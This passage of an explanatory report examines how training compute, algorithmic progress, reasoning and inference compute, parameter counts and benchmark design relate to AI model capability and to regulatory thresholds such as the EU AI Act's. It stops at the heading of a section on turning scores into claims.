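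Tenfold more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model at 20% would move to about 35%, and one at 50% to about 69%. The whole regression explains 53% of the variation in the log-odds (R² = 0.53). Compute accounts for 32% of the total variation and the developer for about 14%.

Among models from the main developers, after allowing for who made a model and when, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute to reach the same score as one at the 90th. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (an assumption added here for illustration), then of two such models, the one with three times the compute scores higher about 70% of the time. A tenfold advantage raises that to 87%, and a hundredfold advantage to 99%.

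The sample probably understates how well compute predicts the results of separate training runs. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, and where the amount of fine-tuning data was unknown, Mertens and colleagues assigned each version its base model's compute. Compute cannot explain differences between models with the same figure. Among 122 models from major developers, compute accounts for 45% of the variation. But in the higher-compute half of that group, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by only 1.6, compared with 3.0 in the other half.

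Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance among the best models of each period. The best score in their data rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. They attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to progress shared by all developers and 0.3 to the developers' own methods. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which reduced the gain by 1.3.

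This result depends heavily on two models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and the 10^27.6 FLOP in the data is an outside estimate. If it is ten times too high, compute's contribution drops to 2.1 and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears. Llama 2 70B was the best early model in the data, but GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was better and used about 25 times as much compute. Part of the 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute that Mertens and colleagues report therefore comes from GPT-4's absence from their data. When they repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, compute was still the largest factor. They excluded reasoning models, which are post-trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on compute.

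### Algorithmic progress and a fixed line

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates of this rate differ partly because they measure different things.

Several estimates of yearly algorithmic progress are close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a set performance halves about every eight months (2.8× a year), a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about 3× from Gundlach and colleagues. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's figure is based on how well models predicted text, so it covers pre-training only. Gundlach and colleagues used the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.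 For task performance, Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress had the same effect as 7.5 times the compute between two periods whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, which works out to roughly 3.4× a year. Nearly all of that gain came in the first half of the interval.

The estimate of about 6× comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gave every model a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's predicted score depends on the difference between the two, and follows an S-shaped curve. They then related capability to training compute F:

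capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same generation use the same methods but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

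This result is fragile because it comes from dividing by a small number. The three Llama generations give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, and yearly falls of about 20×, 5× and 4×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×. The central figure still fits other evidence. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year on this scale. If better methods accounted for 0.3 of that, compute accounted for about 0.25, which implies that frontier training compute grew 4.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

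The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the fall in the minimum compute needed to reach a level of capability already achieved. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, reports a median of 16× per year across its trend lines, in addition to the figure in its title. Its author expects 20× in the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, agreed in the discussion of the post that 3× is too low for catch-up progress.

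Catch-up estimates can be too high for several reasons. Later developers may have tuned their models to the tests or trained them on leaked questions. Later models also use more compute to answer questions, so part of the apparent reduction in training compute has just moved to inference. And some small models get much of their ability from larger ones. For example, Mertens and colleagues report a 50-fold fall in the compute that major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, ending with Nvidia's Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the smaller version to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 figure is too small to include the original model's training.

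For a fixed threshold, catch-up progress is still the relevant kind, because the question is how cheaply someone can now reach a capability that once required a run above the line. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes ln(10) / ln(r) years:

| Yearly fall | Basis of the estimate | Time until a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP needs 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Text prediction, or the price of running open models | 2.1 years |
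| 6× | Best models across 38 benchmarks (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 years |
| 16× | Catch-up, median trend (MIRI) | 0.8 years |
| 60× | Catch-up, headline figure (MIRI) | 0.6 years |

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a capability needed that much training compute at the time. Two years later, still within one legislative term, it would need about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, 2.8 × 10^23 if it fell by a factor of 6, and 3.9 × 10^22 if it fell by a factor of 16, all well below the threshold.

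A single rate of algorithmic progress may not apply to models of every size. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, found that most of the gain in pre-training efficiency over the past decade came from innovations that help more at larger scale. Most of the other innovations they tested had small effects, worth less than tenfold in total. The main example of a scale-dependent innovation is the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts its advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale. A rate measured on frontier models could therefore overstate how much someone with a small budget gains from better methods.

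Heim and Koessler suggest more research on "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the methods. This would correct for drift if the adjustment were known. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, a regulator would have to judge the quality of each developer's data to adjust its compute.

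### Unequal returns within training

According to Epoch AI, pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. Counting all training operations together therefore made little difference. Reasoning training, which mostly uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems in long chains of steps, improves capability much more than pre-training does for the same amount of compute.

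OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, run at its highest effort setting (o1-high), scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o is at 1.77 and o1-high is at 2.28. With Ho and colleagues' average value of k, ordinary scaling would take about 21 times the compute to achieve that difference.

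Part of the gain comes from the longer answers, which use more inference compute, but the model also had to be trained to use them well. DeepSeek reported a similar jump for R1-Zero, which it trained from V3's base model with reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI describes the score rising from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

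Ranking OpenAI's later models by estimated training compute would put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, the more capable model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about six months earlier. Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high-effort setting, at 2.65, a difference about as large as a year's progress at the frontier.

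This distortion may shrink. Epoch AI reports that reasoning-training compute grew about tenfold every three to five months. Growth that fast cannot last once reasoning training takes up a large share of total compute, because further growth then depends on getting more chips. Another big gain would again require a lot of compute, so it would show up in the total. That total would still mix two kinds of operation with different returns, in proportions that outsiders mostly don't know.

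### Compute spent on answering

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use more compute for each answer. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers from which a checking program or a vote selects one. Villalobos and Atkinson compared several such techniques in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) and found that using 10 to 100 times more compute per answer could typically replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. The techniques could replace more training compute on problems where a program can easily check answers, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

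On those terms, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^25, but each answer would cost 10 to 100 times as much to produce. That may be too expensive for a company with millions of users, but it could be well worth it for someone who needs one good answer to a hard question.

Reasoning models have since made it routine to improve performance by using more compute when answering instead of more in training. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at two effort settings. The higher setting scored 7.8 percentage points higher on the paper's own measure of performance, even though both settings had the same parameters and the same training compute.

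Extra inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that it could lift models trained below a threshold to the level of those above it, but that gains from older techniques plateau. Someone with 100,000 times the usual inference compute for a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of it, and getting past a plateau takes substantial research. Reasoning training moved the plateau much further out, and Ord reproduces results in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute.

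Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". He gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training FLOP when the model answers in a single pass but perhaps only 10^24 with repeated sampling and longer reasoning. He asserts these figures without measuring them. At Villalobos and Atkinson's typical rate, cutting training compute a hundredfold would require 100 to 10,000 times more inference compute, but most of their techniques did not allow a trade that large.

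Tools raise capability too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a far stronger programming assistant by connecting it to outside software. Neither improvement takes any extra training compute. A model's developer may not know about such improvements, since customers can build tools themselves.

### Hooker's case against compute

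*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) brought together many of these objections before reasoning models appeared. Sara Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, at the time. She accepts that scaling has produced persuasive gains and that the largest systems will probably keep growing for a time, but she argues that the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly and unpredictably to support a fixed compute threshold.

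Her most direct evidence is that some small models beat large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best daily score for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Over those two years, more and more of the larger models on the leaderboard fell behind the best small ones.

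Hooker gives three reasons why the same training compute can produce different levels of capability. First, removing duplicates and low-quality text from the training data lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer parameters and a shorter run. Second, some techniques improve performance a great deal while adding little or no training compute. She lists instruction tuning, distillation, step-by-step reasoning, longer inputs, tools and retrieval (looking up documents while answering). Third, the architecture determines how much performance each operation yields. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system that recognised cats, and a year later other researchers did the same with two cores and four graphics chips. No forecast based on the designs in use before 2012 would have held afterwards. She expects another such break because current networks learn rare facts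 very inefficiently.

She also doubts that anyone can forecast what a given amount of compute will produce. Scaling laws hold for pre-training loss, but many abilities improve irregularly. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, and small errors in the fit grow when the laws are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. She allows for exceptions, such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

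A single compute threshold also treats different kinds of model unequally. Models for biology or code typically need less compute than general language models, while multilingual models need more because each added language takes up some of the model's capacity. A threshold could therefore apply to a harmless translation model but not to a powerful biology model.

Most of this argument has held up well, and reasoning models have made the point about techniques much stronger. The examples of small models are weaker than they look, because they compare parameters, not compute. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but its training used 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama's used about 15 trillion. Falcon therefore took about five times as much compute, 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP compared with 7.2 × 10^23. BLOOM, trained on 366 billion tokens, took only 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much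 as the much smaller Llama. The leaderboard comparison also sorts models by parameters, so it has the same problem.

A comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B supports Hooker better. Llama took about 12 times as much compute to train, and DeepSeek released V3 only five months later. Yet DeepSeek reported MMLU-Pro scores of 75.9% for V3 and 73.3% for Llama. V3's compute count leaves out the reasoning model that V3 partly learned from, but that omission is another reason the count fails to predict the score.

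### Do the best models still use the most compute?

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer from when GPT-4 was among the leading models, sets out the main reply. It grants that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but says the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. New dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in the largest training runs, even if compute is a poor guide to how the other models rank.

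The two positions are compatible. In Mertens and colleagues' results, compute explains about a third of the variation across all their models but most of the rise in the best scores. When a small model beats a larger one, the larger one is usually older. For example, GPT-4o mini scores slightly higher than the original GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale (1.66 against 1.60), but OpenAI released it 16 months later, when the company's best model already scored 1.77.

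Among models released in 2025, more training compute did not always mean higher capability. GPT-4.5 used one of the largest amounts of training compute when it came out, yet Ho and colleagues place it below o1-high and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and even slightly below o1-mini. GPT-5 then took the lead with less training compute than GPT-4.5. The relationship is harder to check for 2026 models, because OpenAI has not published training compute totals for its models from that year, and a model such as GPT-5.4 performs differently at each effort setting.

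The ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' 2025 data come from companies with very large computing budgets, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Their capability scores lie within about 0.2 of each other, which is less than half a year's progress. Epoch AI criticizes compute counts but still expects frontier capabilities to keep arising "at the top of compute spend". These companies also do a lot of computing that the training total leaves out. OpenAI could train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 partly because it had already done the research behind its reasoning models.

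## What a parameter count tells

The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model takes up, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much computation it needs for each token. The total also gives a rough idea of how many facts the model can store. It is a poor guide to reasoning or programming ability, because developers keep improving both without adding parameters.

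### Memory

The memory needed to store a model's parameters is the parameter count times the bytes each parameter occupies. Developers usually release models with 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, so 70 billion parameters take 140 GB. Users can round each parameter to 4 bits, which shrinks the model to 35 GB with some loss of quality. A running model needs additional memory for the text it is processing.

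The files are often larger than this estimate. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about one trillion parameters, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026). At exactly 4 bits each, the parameters would take about 500 GB. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts the 4-bit file at about 610 GB, probably because such formats keep some parameters at higher precision and also store scaling factors. The smallest version, nominally 1-bit, takes 233 GB, or nearly 2 bits per parameter.

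The memory a model needs helps determine who can run it once its developer has published the files. Mistral recommends four data-centre chips for the 4-bit version, which is too big even for a Mac with 512 GB of memory. Most hobbyists therefore can't run it on their own machines, although anyone with the money can rent the chips by the hour.

### Computation per token

Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a dense 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion FLOP to generate each token.

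In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of alternative blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Mistral Small 4 has 128 experts and uses four for each token. The router may pick a different four for the next token, so all 128 have to stay in memory.

Gerke, in *Large 4*, gives about 49 billion active parameters for Mistral Large 4, and NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) gives 6.5 billion for Small 4. Memory and computation then come apart:

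| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 16 bits | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | about 49 billion | about 2,000 GB | about 98 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB | 810 billion |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 238 GB | 13 billion |
| A dense 70B model | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 GB | 140 billion |
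| A dense 7B model | 7 billion | 7 billion | 14 GB | 14 billion |

Large 4 needs about two and a half times the memory of Llama 3.1 405B but only an eighth of the computation per token. A server handling many users at once may use nearly every expert, so the mixture-of-experts design reduces computation without reducing the number of chips needed to hold the model.

Even the active parameter count depends on what people include. Lautier gives 52 billion for Mistral Large 4, while Gerke gives 49 billion, perhaps because only Lautier counts the image-reading component. NVIDIA lists the earlier Mistral Large 3 with 41 billion active parameters, about 39 billion for language and 2.5 billion for images.

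The cost of completing a task also depends on how many tokens the model writes. Lautier reports that Large 4 scores one point below the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on an index of programming tasks but uses 47% fewer tokens per task. A model with more active parameters can therefore be cheaper to use than one with fewer.

### Stored facts

A model stores facts in its parameters, so the number of parameters limits how much it can memorise. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as a country's capital, and found a limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when they stored each parameter in 8 bits. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

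Other experiments give different limits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted their method to random labels and found about 0.8. At these rates, a 70-billion-parameter model could memorise between 7 and 32 GB of information. This range is also an extrapolation, because the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters.

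*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions. Many were about obscure facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the year a minor museum opened. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameter count, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores.

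For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in Li's scores and active parameters 41%. That makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) replicated an earlier version of Li's paper in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and argue that these percentages overstate the difference. Most of the active counts lay between 10 and 40 billion, and such a narrow range lowers the correlation. When they compared typical errors in predicting size, the error for active parameters was only about 13% larger.

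Stored knowledge also matters less when a model has a search tool. A small model that cannot recall a chemical's properties can look them up.

### Capability per parameter

Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and slightly more training compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B went much further in the same direction, as scores on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, show:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
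|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 67% |

Llama, the smallest of the three models, nearly matches Chinchilla, the best, and the largest model comes last. Extra training data can explain Llama's result even without better methods. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for a model of Llama's size and training data, against 1.94 for Chinchilla. This near-tie is only a rough check, because the formula's constants come from different data than Llama's. Meta also had better data and methods by 2024, which may also have helped.

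*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) estimates how fast capability per parameter is rising. It defines a model's effective size as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, and its capability density as effective size divided by actual size. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The paper found that the highest density among open models released since 2023 doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, density rises about twelvefold in a year, so a 6-billion-parameter model could match the best 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier.

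The exact rate is not very reliable. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it changes with the benchmarks and the reference models. Sturb and LawrenceC object that Xiao and colleagues trained their own reference models, which were tiny. They also suggest that density may have risen simply because developers were spending more compute on small models, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B.

Li's results suggest that density has risen for reasoning but hardly at all for facts. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, models of a given size gained about 2 percentage points a month. On his own questions, they gained about 0.1 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn this result in the earlier data, for example by allowing for differences between developers, but it held each time.

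Parameter count also explained only 52% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores among 30 models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it explained 90%, though Li had scores for just ten models. A regulator would have to constantly revise a parameter threshold for reasoning ability, but could leave one for stored knowledge in place for years.

### Parameters in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses parameter counts mainly to decide whether a model is general-purpose, which is separate from whether it is dangerous. Under Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance, models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data "should be considered to display significant generality". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves.

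In its guidelines, the European Commission replaced this criterion with an indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP, which its *General FAQ* describes as typical for training a one-billion-parameter model on large datasets. By the standard formula, such a model would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens to use that much compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training would take only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 800 times less. The two criteria therefore agree only for small models with very long training runs.

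The count appears again in Annex XIII, which lists seven criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The number of parameters is listed first, and the other criteria include the amount of data, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex gives no figure for the parameter count and does not distinguish total from active parameters, which differ by a factor of twenty in Mistral Large 4.

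### Size labels in marketing

Developers release open models in size classes such as "7B", but these labels are approximate. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 6.7 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B has 7.6 billion. Google's Gemma 7B has about 8.5 billion. Nearly 0.8 billion of those are in its embedding table, which converts each token into numbers, but the count would round to 8 billion even without them.

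Gemma is 27% larger than Llama 2, which gives it an advantage when "7B" models are compared. The label also misleads buyers about memory. At 16 bits each, 7 billion parameters take 14 GB and would fit on a 16 GB graphics card, but Gemma takes 17 GB. Google did not hide this, since it published the full parameter breakdown in its technical report. Outsiders can only guess whether it chose the lower number to look better beside its rivals.

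Google has also used "effective" counts. Its Gemma 3n models E2B and E4B have about 5 and 8 billion parameters, but their names give effective counts of 2 and 4 billion because a device can keep part of each model outside its main processor's fast memory. This effective size describes memory use, whereas Xiao and colleagues' measure describes performance. Someone who mistakes E4B for an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model will underestimate how much storage it needs and may be too impressed by its scores. Here too, Google gave the full counts when it announced the models.

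Mistral's model names don't correspond to fixed sizes. Mistral Small 3 was a dense model with 24 billion parameters. Small 4 has five times as many in total but uses about a quarter as many for each token, so it is "small" only in the compute it uses per token. NVIDIA's name for Small 4, "119B A6B", is more useful because it gives both the total parameter count and the number used for each token.

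Press coverage of Large 4 led with its total of a trillion parameters. Mistral claims that the model significantly outperforms any open model from the United States or Europe, but Lautier reports that it ranks only fifth among open models on a general index of capability. Putting total parameters in the headline encourages readers to expect a higher ranking. The total is still the correct figure for anyone buying hardware, and its prominence is not evidence that Mistral meant to deceive.

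### Undisclosed sizes

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, in 2020. In 2023 it withheld the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Leading developers of closed models now generally keep their parameter counts secret, so public comparisons with those models depend on estimates.

Li made such estimates by finding the size at which an open model would be expected to get the same score on his factual questions. The first version of his paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that circulated widely on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC then found that his code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models most, because they guess more often and so lose more points for wrong answers. The line relating score to size became flatter, so a high score implied a far larger model. Sturb and LawrenceC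 also judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion, but they warned against believing the new estimate too.

Li conceded in reply that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. For some open models, the method's errors are larger than these intervals allow. It estimates about 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and about 490 billion for Nemotron-70B.

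Models that decline to answer also look smaller than they are. Li's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus drops from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, and he attributes the drop to more frequent refusals.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates a model's size by testing how well it continues famous texts, such as scripture and classic novels, that nearly every developer includes in training. This gives a minimum size, since the model may be able to memorize much more than these texts. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) instead uses response times and the probabilities a model assigns to its next token. Its 32 test models had at most 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the technique would work on models with trillions.

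The EU's AI Office can request documentation of a model's architecture and number of parameters from its provider under Annex XI of the AI Act, so it does not need any of these methods.

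## What benchmark scores measure

To produce a benchmark score, somebody picks a sample of tasks, a test harness presents them to the model, a scoring rule turns each response into a mark, and a formula combines the marks into one number. A developer, buyer or regulator then uses the number to support a claim, such as that the model reasons well. Errors can enter at each of these steps even when nobody cheats.

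*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers handle these steps. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut them to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

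The review's percentages depend on judgement, and two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review does not cover benchmarks that company labs publish without peer review. It records what authors reported, so a benchmark may be valid even if its authors never defended its validity.

### The task sample

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of a much larger set of possible tasks. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% used only tasks from datasets that were easy to get. Such datasets can have features that distort the result. For example, the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high AIME score is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers, on which language models perform worse. Fewer than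 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query.

A small sample adds random error even if the tasks are well chosen. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, has 43 of them. Suppose a model solves 30, or 69.8%. The standard error is

√(0.698 × 0.302 / 43) ≈ 0.070

and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 56% to 83%. If the 43 problems were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the model's score on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere in that range. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 problems. For scores close to 100%, this formula gives impossible upper limits, so statisticians use others. Wilson's method gives 88% to 99.6% for a model that solves 42 of the 43.

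Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of this noise, since both face the same hard ones. But suppose model A solves 8 problems that model B misses, and B solves 3 that A misses. Two equally good models would split 11 such problems at least that unevenly about 23% of the time, so A's lead of nearly 12 percentage points is weak evidence that A is better. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

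Benchmark problems can also be faulty. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but in June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which implies an original total of 350. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models most. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 90%, while one that solves a fifth of them drops from 20% to about 18%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 80 points to 72. Some of the errors in FrontierMath may not have affected an answer, but there were so many changes that it isn't safe to compare scores on the old and new versions.

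### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, the foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

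Those two scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. The main difference is that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

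OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same problem two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

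Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score better measures what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. The same interface can still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it puts them at a disadvantage.

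Many readers saw a comparison that mixed the two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in the outlet's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

### Marks and averages

The most common scoring rule is exact matching, which accepts only a response identical to the stored answer. At least 81% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used it for some tasks. FrontierMath is similarly strict. The model submits a short program, which earns one point if it produces the right answer within 30 seconds and none otherwise. This makes marking easy and consistent, but a model can lose the point through a programming mistake after getting the mathematics right. Benchmarks that require answers in a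 special data format have the same weakness, because they partly test formatting.

Another option is to have a language model grade free-form answers, but this can introduce its own bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which pairs of benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. A shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared stated subject (regression coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). Benchmarks graded by a language model mostly agreed with each other, whatever their stated subject.

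The scoring rule also determines what "human level" means. In OpenAI's launch post for Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He based this on a result from the Provider Adapter harness, in which Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A model could therefore beat the average tester and still score far below the official human baseline.

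Averaging the scores also hides differences between models. Two models may both score 50% on a programming test, one by solving all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, the other by solving half of each. The first is more dependable for routine work, and the second may be more useful for a hard problem if someone can check its answers. About 61% of the reviewed benchmarks defined their subject as a combination of abilities. For these, Bean and colleagues recommend scoring each ability separately.

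### From a score to a claim

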